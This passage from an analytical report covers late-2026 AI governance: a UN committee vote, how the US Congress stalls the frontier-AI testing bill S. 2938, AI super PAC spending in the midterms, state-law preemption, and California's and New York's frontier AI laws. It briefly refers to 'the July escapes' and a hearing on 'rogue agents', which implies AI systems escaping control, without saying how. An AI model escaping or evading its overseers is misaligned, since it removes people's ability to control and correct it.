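The General Assembly would be a difficult route too. On 25 November one of its committees approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft only affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and addressed support for its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The United States, the European Union and Britain objected, while Canada described its objections as mainly procedural (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Norway also voted against it, two months after its prime minister called for an international institution. If governments that want more oversight can divide over a text this mild, a resolution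 on red lines would need long preparation and a sponsor they trust.

At the launch, Semafor correctly predicted that the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to enact red lines. It also expected such pleas to go unaddressed, but within a year 20 governments had responded with requests of their own. The July escapes probably influenced them more than the call did.

### How former leaders reach governments

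Former leaders often know the people now in office, and a sitting prime minister risks little by taking their calls. They also know which official drafts a country's position and when it can still be changed. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, signed both of The Elders' appeals. Jonas Gahr Støre, the current prime minister, whose name comes first on the September statement, worked for her in the prime minister's office and later at the World Health Organization. There is no evidence that she persuaded him to act on AI, but she could probably have contacted him directly.

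A campaign can use famous names to get meetings for its staff. The Red Lines organisers report that they engaged diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. Officials can test ideas at such workshops without committing their ministers to them.

Former leaders' access to governments does not give them authority to commit a country to a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister can do so by virtue of the office. Anyone else normally needs written authority from the government, and many treaties also need parliament's approval. Robinson, Santos and Letta speak only for themselves. Ireland's prime minister signed the September statement, but the governments of Colombia and Italy signed neither that statement nor the Paris Call.

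Serving leaders also have to consider things their predecessors can ignore, such as the threat of American tariffs. Robinson left the Irish presidency in 1997, Letta left office in 2014 and Santos in 2018, so none of them had to choose between a limit on frontier AI and good relations with Washington.

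## How does Congress stop a bill that has supporters?

Congress stops most bills by not acting on them. A bill normally needs a committee's approval, time on the floor of both chambers, 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. The people who control these steps can usually block a bill without voting against it or giving a reason. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, has not received committee approval.

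### The path of S. 2938

Hawley introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. According to the U.S. Senate text, the Senate sent it that day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, normally picks the committee according to a bill's main subject. The choice hurt the bill because neither of its sponsors sits on Commerce; both are on the Judiciary Committee, where they held their 2023 hearings on licensing.

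The bill's next step would be a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Ted Cruz, the Commerce chair, decides whether to schedule one. He dislikes audits and risk assessments, so he has little reason to take up a bill on compulsory testing. Under Senate rules, a majority of the committee, here 15 of 28 members, can call a meeting if the chair refuses, but senators almost never do this.

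Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had joined in March, was the only one of the 28 who was a cosponsor in June 2026, according to LegisLetter. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. Three months later the committee had not taken it up.

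None of the committee's 13 Democrats had signed on either. The most senior of them, Maria Cantwell, wants the national laboratories to lead federal testing, and S. 2938 would set up something similar at the Energy Department, which runs most of those laboratories. In October she published her own six-principle framework, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) identified federal testing as the framework's main feature. Cantwell is the most likely person to chair the committee from January, and a future chair has more to gain by writing a bill than by cosponsoring another senator's.

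Senators can bypass a committee by placing a new bill directly on the calendar, the list of bills ready for debate. But the majority leader, currently John Thune of South Dakota, decides which bills the Senate takes up, and floor time is scarce. The Senate sat for 664 hours from January to August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Even after the Senate votes to end debate on a bill, opponents can use up to 30 more hours, so 22 bills that each took the full 30 would have filled nearly all of that time.

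Under the filibuster, 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports, because ending debate takes 60 votes. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that senators once had to keep talking to delay a bill but can now simply object. Republicans hold 53 seats until January. If all 47 Democrats and independents supported S. 2938, along with Hawley and Blackburn, it would still need 11 more Republicans to reach 60. The bill has never reached the floor, so nobody has had to filibuster it.

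The House would have to pass the same text, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely controls what it votes on. In September he said the leading laboratories should slow down if they wanted to and "don't need the government to tell them", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He was rejecting a moratorium, and S. 2938 isn't one, but he didn't sound eager to pass other limits.

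The president could then sign the bill or veto it. If he did neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, it would become law unless Congress had adjourned. The Congressional Record lists no vetoes between January and August 2026. Vetoes are rare when the president's party controls both chambers, because its leaders seldom send him a bill he opposes.

### How many bills become law?

Members of the last full Congress (2023–24) introduced 19,315 measures, of which 275, or 1.4 percent, became law, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. By mid-June 2026, the current Congress had enacted 101 of 16,767, or 0.6 percent. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, projected from the first 14½ months that this Congress was on course for about 130 laws, the fewest since at least 1973–74. The final count will probably be higher, because members introduce more bills early in a Congress and pass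 more of them late.

LegiScan's totals almost certainly include resolutions that cannot become law because they only express an opinion or settle internal business. Such resolutions made up 14 percent of the measures introduced in the first eight months of 2026. If they made up the same share in the previous Congress, about 1.7 percent of the measures that could have become law did.

The Congressional Record's figures for bills that started in the Senate, as S. 2938 did, show where most of them stop:

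| Stage, January to August 2026 | Senate bills |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 1,804 |
| Sent to the floor by a Senate committee | 150 |
| Passed by the Senate | 77 |
| Passed by the House | 21 |
| Became law | 17 |

These rows do not follow a single group of bills, because some that advanced in 2026 were introduced the year before. But by far the largest drop comes in committee, where about eight of every 100 bills that senators introduce are sent to the floor. It is therefore very common for a bill to spend more than a year in committee.

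For AI bills, the trackers give examples but not a reliable rate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted statute in Steptoe's selection. It is also one of nine technology bills that LegisLetter lists as related to S. 2938. Of the other eight, three had passed the House by February 2026 and five had not left committee. None of the three that passed the House would limit developers, and one of them would help small businesses with AI.

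Introducing a bill takes almost no effort, and many sponsors do it to show voters where they stand, attract press coverage or set out terms for a later negotiation. The 98 percent failure rate therefore overstates how often Congress blocked something its members seriously wanted. On 29 March 2023 Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced 521 funding bills, none of which went any further. They account for nearly 3 percent of everything introduced in that Congress.

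Sanders's data centre moratorium is probably a bill of this kind, since it goes far beyond what any recent Congress would accept. S. 2938 is harder to classify. Senators from both parties wrote it with detailed duties, deadlines and fines, which suggests they hoped to pass it. But it gained only one supporter in nine months, so they either did little to recruit colleagues or had little success.

The rate also looks worse because members often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and at most one copy can become law. Leaders also fold smaller bills into large ones, and the originals then count as failures. The defence act of December 2025 counts as a single law, though it ran to 1,259 pages, according to GovTrack.us' *Congress’s productive 2025 (And don’t let anyone tell you otherwise)*.

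### The votes in the next Congress

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters of S. 2938, Sanders's two bills and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them and recruit cosponsors again. A sponsor can do both within days, so losing any progress in committee would be a greater setback, though S. 2938 has made none.

Democrats will control both chambers. They won 56 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with the party, according to Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. In the House they have 260 of the 435 seats, with two races still undecided on 4 December, as Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reported. If every member votes and all Democrats vote the same way, the numbers are these:

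| Vote | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both undecided House races, they will need only 28 House Republicans to override a veto.

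A modest testing bill could realistically win four Republican senators, presumably including Hawley. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because a quarter of the 44 Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

Democrats may not all vote the same way, however. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. The House majority is large enough that 42 Democrats could vote against a bill without defeating it. Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, told Lee that the narrow majorities of recent years had given small groups within a party a lot of influence.

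Democratic defections are harder to overcome in the Senate, where each Democrat who opposes a bill adds one to the number of Republicans needed to end a filibuster. Three defections would raise that number from four to seven. Several of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, and could be harder to persuade to support a strict bill.

A simple majority of senators could weaken or abolish the filibuster by setting a new precedent, a move known as the nuclear option. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to end the 60-vote rule, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer has not committed to either keeping or ending the rule. Mesa expects no decisive fight over it before the 2028 election, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Without the filibuster, Democrats would no longer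 need four Republican votes to pass a bill in the Senate, but they would need eleven to override a Trump veto.

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January, have proposed a smaller change, which itself needs 67 votes. It would keep the 60-vote threshold in general but let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, and would cut the 30 hours of further floor time to 12. A new version of S. 2938 might benefit, depending on how the rule defined "bipartisan".

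### Ways around the blockage

Supporters of a stalled bill can try to attach it to one that Congress has to pass, usually the annual defence bill. The defence bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but few senators would block the whole bill over one clause.

The leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final text in private, and they are the main people who can stop a provision at that point. In 2025 the negotiators left out a Senate provision that would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China, but they included controls on American investment in Chinese AI. Even the former officials who tried to influence the 2026 bill did not ask for limits on developing frontier models in the United States.

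Congress can also attach unrelated laws to spending bills. In April 2024 it used a foreign aid package to pass the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. So Congress can impose binding limits on a technology company this way when leaders of both parties want them. It has not yet used a spending bill to require testing of frontier models or to ban superintelligence.

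Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, need only 51 votes in the Senate, so they can pass even when they are highly controversial. GovTrack.us calculates that the senators who voted for the 2025 reconciliation act represented 44 percent of the population. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a duty to test AI models would very likely be excluded, even with fines attached. House Republicans tried to use reconciliation in 2025 for the opposite purpose, to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

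In the House, 218 members can force a vote that the Speaker does not want by signing a discharge petition. This worked for the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bill reached the floor over Speaker Johnson's objections, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and Trump signed it, according to The Independent.

Democrats hold 214 seats in the outgoing House, so a petition for an AI bill would need signatures from at least four other members. The AI Kill Switch Act has not reached the floor this way. Its supporters will need a petition less from January, because the next Speaker will almost certainly be Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, who called for "decisive congressional action" on AI in September.

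The Senate can pass a bill in moments by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block the attempt by objecting. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate this way in 2025 because almost nobody wants to publicly oppose a law against publishing intimate images without consent. A testing mandate would not pass this way, since many senators think it would slow American companies in competition with China.

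### Many committees and few specialists

Several committees have jurisdiction over parts of AI policy, so a broad bill has to satisfy more than one chair. The House often sends a bill to two committees at once. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Oversight, according to LegisLetter. The Senate usually sends a bill to only one committee, but a bill that combined testing, liability and chip controls would cover subjects handled by Commerce, Judiciary and Banking, and all three chairs would expect to influence it.

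In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar request in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen on 19 November. He also asked the next leader to support outside evaluation of AI and consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

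Speed was one reason for the interest in a new committee. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee of both chambers that would work alongside existing committees. Since Van Hollen lost, the joint committee's prospects depend a good deal on Schumer.

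A new committee would speed up legislation only if it could send bills to the floor, which the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cannot do. A similar AI committee could hold hearings and publish proposals, but the existing chairs would still decide which bills got a markup. Giving it more power would mean taking some from those chairs, who rarely give up jurisdiction willingly.

Hickenlooper wanted the committee to have enough resources to help the Senate keep pace with the technology. Congress has had fewer technical specialists since 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of about 140 people that studied scientific questions for members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has since built up a technology team, and fellowships place some engineers in congressional offices. But many aides who handle AI also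 handle several other subjects, and they often depend on companies and campaign groups for technical advice.

Both S. 2938 and Sanders and Casar's ban leave important terms undefined. Committees usually fix such faults in markup, so a bill that never gets a markup still has them, and its opponents can keep citing them as reasons not to take it up.

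## What political pressures work against limits in Washington?

The leaders who control the House and Senate calendars have had several reasons not to take up bills on frontier AI. AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections, President Trump wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, many members fear that limits would help China, and supporters of limits disagree about which laws they want. Congress has also spent much of the time it gives to AI arguing about whether to override state laws. That dispute is the best documented of these obstacles, but from January Trump's opposition will probably be the largest.

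### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support.

The two main networks want different laws. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an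 associated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Donors gave much more than the super PACs spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, including gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors.

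About two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending went on the race of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law and ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejected the idea that super PAC money had simply bought the result.

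Leading the Future was more cautious after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The losing bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The table combines Sataua's results with those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

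| Competitive race | Network and its choice | Money | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group, for Graham (R) | $4.1–4.8 million | No |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Flint (R) | $590,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | No |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Yes |
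| Florida 25th | Public First, for Singer (R) | $857,000 | No |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, for Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | No |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, against Evans (R) | $600,000 | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Ricketts (R) | About $270,000 | Yes |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of these four races and Public First in two of four. The fuller tallies don't support two claims Hashim (2026) made the morning after the election in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*: that safety groups had "won big" and that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered.

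### What the results can show about influence

A political group can achieve a high win rate by funding candidates who would have won anyway, so the rate proves very little about its influence. An article on Ted Lieu's House website reports that, of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

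The losses in November also prove little. Groups that favour lighter regulation had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Republicans then lost almost everywhere, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's money.

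Much of the advertising also avoided the subject of AI, so voters who liked those ads were not endorsing light regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study of more than 300 online campaigns, found that Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting "against MAGA", while another ad promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that an industry-funded ad for the same Texan did not mention AI.

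Candidates who did raise the subject mostly attacked the industry. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, and cited estimates of $60 million in spending. The group campaigns against big technology companies, so it had a reason to count generously. But campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so these messages are fair evidence that the campaigns thought voters distrusted the industry.

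Super PACs may influence members mainly through fear. If a senator drops an AI bill to avoid a $10 million campaign against her, the super PAC has no reason to spend, so her decision never appears in election records. To measure this influence, a researcher would need to compare members' behaviour before and after the threat appeared. But Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, so there is almost no earlier support for comparable bills in this Congress to use as a baseline.

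Direct donations don't show simple vote-buying either. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, lists about $109,000 from AI companies and executives to House Speaker Mike Johnson, $104,000 to Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, and $97,000 to Ro Khanna, who wants an agreement with China on AI safety. Donors who give similar amounts to people with such different views are probably paying for access to whoever holds power.

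If fear of the industry's money did hold members back, it should now weaken, as Hashim expects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed one form of it, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz on a shorter freeze with some exemptions, then withdrew within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

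That margin overstates opposition to the freeze. Cruz, the freeze's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. A senator who wanted a weaker freeze, or wanted the tax bill to pass quickly, could vote the same way as one who wanted states to regulate AI strictly. The vote shows that a ten-year freeze could not pass that day, not that 99 senators supported limits on developers.

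The White House then tried to put a freeze into the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to take legal action against states that had passed AI laws, as Representative Lori Trahan recounts in her opinion article *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The prospect of a lawsuit could still discourage a state from legislating.

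Fighting these attempts took effort that supporters of limits could have put into federal bills. Trahan writes that for two years supporting AI safety in Washington meant "playing defense", including blocking federal freezes and keeping state bills from being weakened. She took part in those fights and has an interest in how people remember them, but the sequence of votes and orders supports her account.

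Preemption also complicates any deal on a federal law. The companies want one set of national rules, so they might accept mandatory testing if the law also ended stricter state rules. Supporters of state laws fear that Congress would replace those laws with something weaker, and companies fear having to obey a federal law on top of the state ones. Two members who agree on what a developer should do can therefore still vote on opposite sides because they disagree about whether California may require more.

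Trahan's November outline for the FRONTIER Act dropped much of the protection from state rules that she and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had first offered companies. It would also put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, make developers report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. To support it, Obernolte would have to accept a stricter federal law and give up most of what the companies would get in return.

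State laws also help supporters of limits. A company that faces different rules in California, New York and Illinois has a reason to ask Congress for a federal law, and would have much less reason if Congress barred states from acting. So the Senate's vote in 2025 delayed supporters but preserved their best bargaining position.

### A president who wants to win superintelligence

Trump talks about superintelligence as a prize. In his September speech to the UN, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that America was leading China "by a lot" and that "we're going to keep it that way".

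Trump's claim about the U.S. lead in AI weakens his case for hurrying. A country that is far ahead can test a model for three months before release and stay ahead, while one that is barely ahead might lose its lead. Supporters of testing could use his estimate to argue their case.

Trump does not appear to have threatened to veto any particular frontier AI bill. He has had little need to, because the Republican leaders of this Congress have not sent him one. That will change in January, when Democrats take over both chambers.

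Suppose a testing bill has exactly the four Republican senators it needs to get past a filibuster. If Trump is willing to sign it, each of the four can say that it became law because of their vote. If he has threatened a veto, the four will have defied him without producing a law unless seven more Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans join them in overriding it. Each will therefore want to know that others will join before committing, and no one will commit if they all wait for each other.

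Members face considerable personal risk because Trump can support a challenger in their next primary, though those who plan to retire have less to fear. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, lost his Republican primary this year, according to the Citation Needed tracker.

If Democrats expect Trump to veto a bill, they can vote for severe penalties without having to answer for the effects, and their leaders can use the veto as a campaign issue in 2028. Those penalties would make the bill harder for Republicans to support and less likely to become law later. A veto threat could therefore push the two parties further apart even if Trump never carries it out.

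Hashim thinks Trump may sign a strong AI bill. He argues that the president hates losing, may replace the advisers he blames for the midterms, and will face less resistance from AI companies that are preparing for a Democratic successor. He expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027. This is possible, since Trump has already accepted voluntary testing and his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But those measures left the decisions with his administration. A statute would bind him too, so his record of intervening in the industry is weak evidence that he would sign one.

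### How members use the China argument

The argument against limits is that they would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and that falling behind China would be worse than the dangers of moving fast. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said in June that America "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge". Several Republicans at his hearing warned that restricting American companies too aggressively could help Chinese competitors (New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026)). Brian Babin, a Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, has also argued that winning the race requires smart policy rather than government control (Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*).

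The argument is powerful in Congress partly because it also appeals to members who worry about AI. Joni Ernst and Gary Peters both raised it at September's hearing on rogue agents, although Ernst wanted stronger safeguards. The argument also gives members a respectable reason to oppose a bill that their donors or party leaders dislike, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason came first.

Members who want limits have answered each part of the opposing argument. Trahan disputes that limits slow anyone down, pointing out that California's frontier AI law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. That is a good reply to the administration's claim that even transparency rules would give up America's lead. But California lets developers release what they like as long as they follow their own published plans, so its experience provides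 almost no evidence about the effects of a pause or a licence.

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, questions the purpose of the AI race. He wrote on 4 December that "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans" (Kelly (2026), in *The AI Race America Needs to Win*). That goal will appeal to voters worried about their jobs, but it doesn't address Scott's fear that a hostile government could gain a military advantage.

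Khanna accepts that China's actions matter and wants to change them. He timed his request for an inspection agreement to President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, and urged Trump and Xi to focus on AI safety. If both countries slowed down, neither would fall behind because of it. His answer is the strongest of the three because it would still work if limits proved burdensome. A former official who distrusts Beijing would reply that inspectors might miss cheating, and Khanna does not explain in his short statement what they would inspect.

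Some conservatives now accept part of Khanna's reasoning. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that if Washington is considering a slower pace, it must seriously try to make China hold back too.

Khanna's approach gives Trump another way to block limits at home, because it makes them conditional on an agreement with China, which only the president can negotiate. Sanders and Casar's ban avoids that problem because it would not depend on such an agreement.

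### What supporters of limits disagree about

Bernie Sanders and Casar want a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development. Maria Cantwell wants federal testing, and the FRONTIER Act began as a bill on audits and transparency. Each proposal has its own sponsors, and a member who has committed to one may hesitate to join another. Opponents can also portray the mildest proposal as a first step towards the strictest.

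But the disagreement need not stop a bill. Testing could attract the widest coalition, because legislators who want a ban can vote for it as an improvement on having no federal rule, while those who want only transparency cannot vote for a ban. That may not hold if supporters of a ban think testing would give Congress an excuse to stop there. The positions are also getting closer. Trahan once thought strong transparency rules were the best she could hope for, but she now calls them "table stakes", and her new outline includes a power to pause models. Casar shares her objection to letting companies set their own rules, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

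Amodei outlined a similar law for frontier laboratories in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported his call in September for a slowdown, but that does not commit them to every part of this law.

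David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December report by Axios. He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Safety staff, assessments and resident evaluators cost a lot whatever a company's size, so Anthropic could afford them more easily than a new rival. A regulator that depended on the largest companies for expertise might also come to see the industry as they do.

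Some parts of the plan don't fit that charge well. It targets frontier laboratories, so most small companies would be exempt. The waiting period would probably affect the leading developer first, because it has the strongest model, and competitors could catch up in the meantime. Anthropic would also give officials the power to stop its own training. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make the public safer, so Sacks's objection is a better reason to check who is exempt and who appoints the evaluators than to reject the idea.

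OpenAI was asking Congress for rules it said it already met while a super PAC that its co-founder Greg Brockman helps fund was spending against state regulation, as The Next Web pointed out. The federal rules would cost the company little and might free it from stricter ones.

The executives' support may make a law harder to pass because it gives Republicans who distrust big technology companies a reason to vote no, although it also undermines the claim that nobody in the industry wants limits. Hawley has already opposed letting the companies agree among themselves to slow down.

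### Which pressure has the best evidence?

The fight over preempting state AI laws works against limits in Washington. Its effect is visible in a bill, a Senate vote, a failed attempt to amend the defence bill, and an executive order, each of which took up the time of members on both sides. This evidence doesn't show that Congress would have passed a testing law without the attempts to override the states, since Republican leaders had other reasons to avoid one.

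The evidence on the president's opposition is nearly as good. His statements are public, his administration has acted on them, and the number of votes needed to override a veto is fixed. But no strong frontier bill has reached his desk yet, so we can only guess whether he would veto one.

Members of Congress openly and often cite competition with China as a reason to oppose limits, but the same concern has led them to support strict limits on chip exports, and some of them also want safeguards at home. It probably affects which limits they choose more than whether they want any. Disagreement among supporters explains why cosponsors are spread over several bills, but not why committee chairs declined to hold votes on any of them.

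Of these pressures, money has the weakest evidence relative to the attention it receives. The sums are well documented, but nobody has shown that they changed a member's position on a frontier AI bill. The new Congress will make it easier to tell these explanations apart. If Democratic chairs bring a testing bill to a vote and it fails because too few Republicans defy Trump, that will be evidence of the president's influence. If the bill stalls under Democratic leaders, who no longer need Republican votes in the House, industry influence and divisions among Democrats will become more plausible explanations.

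## Which binding limits have taken effect, and by what route?

Binding rules on frontier AI are in force in California and the European Union, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, although Congress has passed no law on licensing AI. The state laws mainly make developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, while the EU can order a company to take a model off the market. None of these measures limits how capable a model may be.

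### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. According to the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), it would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

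Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the bill's many opponents in Silicon Valley. That summer, Wiener gave up plans for a larger state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

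Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Both of his earlier objections apply to SB 53 as well, since it covers only very large models, places its heaviest duties on the richest developers, and takes no account of what customers use the models for. His stated reasons therefore can't fully explain why he changed his mind. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 demands much less. Wiener left out the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the board and the duties on computing suppliers. He took key elements from a report by experts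 Newsom had recruited at the time of the veto (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Newsom was the most important opponent to change position. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, but welcomed the law after he signed it. Some trade associations and investors remained opposed.

The law requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and it forbids them to punish employees who report dangers. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill does not require such summaries.

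A majority of the legislature had voted in favor both times. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not done so for more than 40 years, so in practice an AI bill needs the governor's consent.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, the assembly member whose later run for Congress drew a lot of AI money, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

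Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Hochul did so here on 19 December 2025, according to Davis Polk. The state Senate voted 58 to 1 for the amendments she had agreed with the sponsors, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and she signed them in March.

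| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
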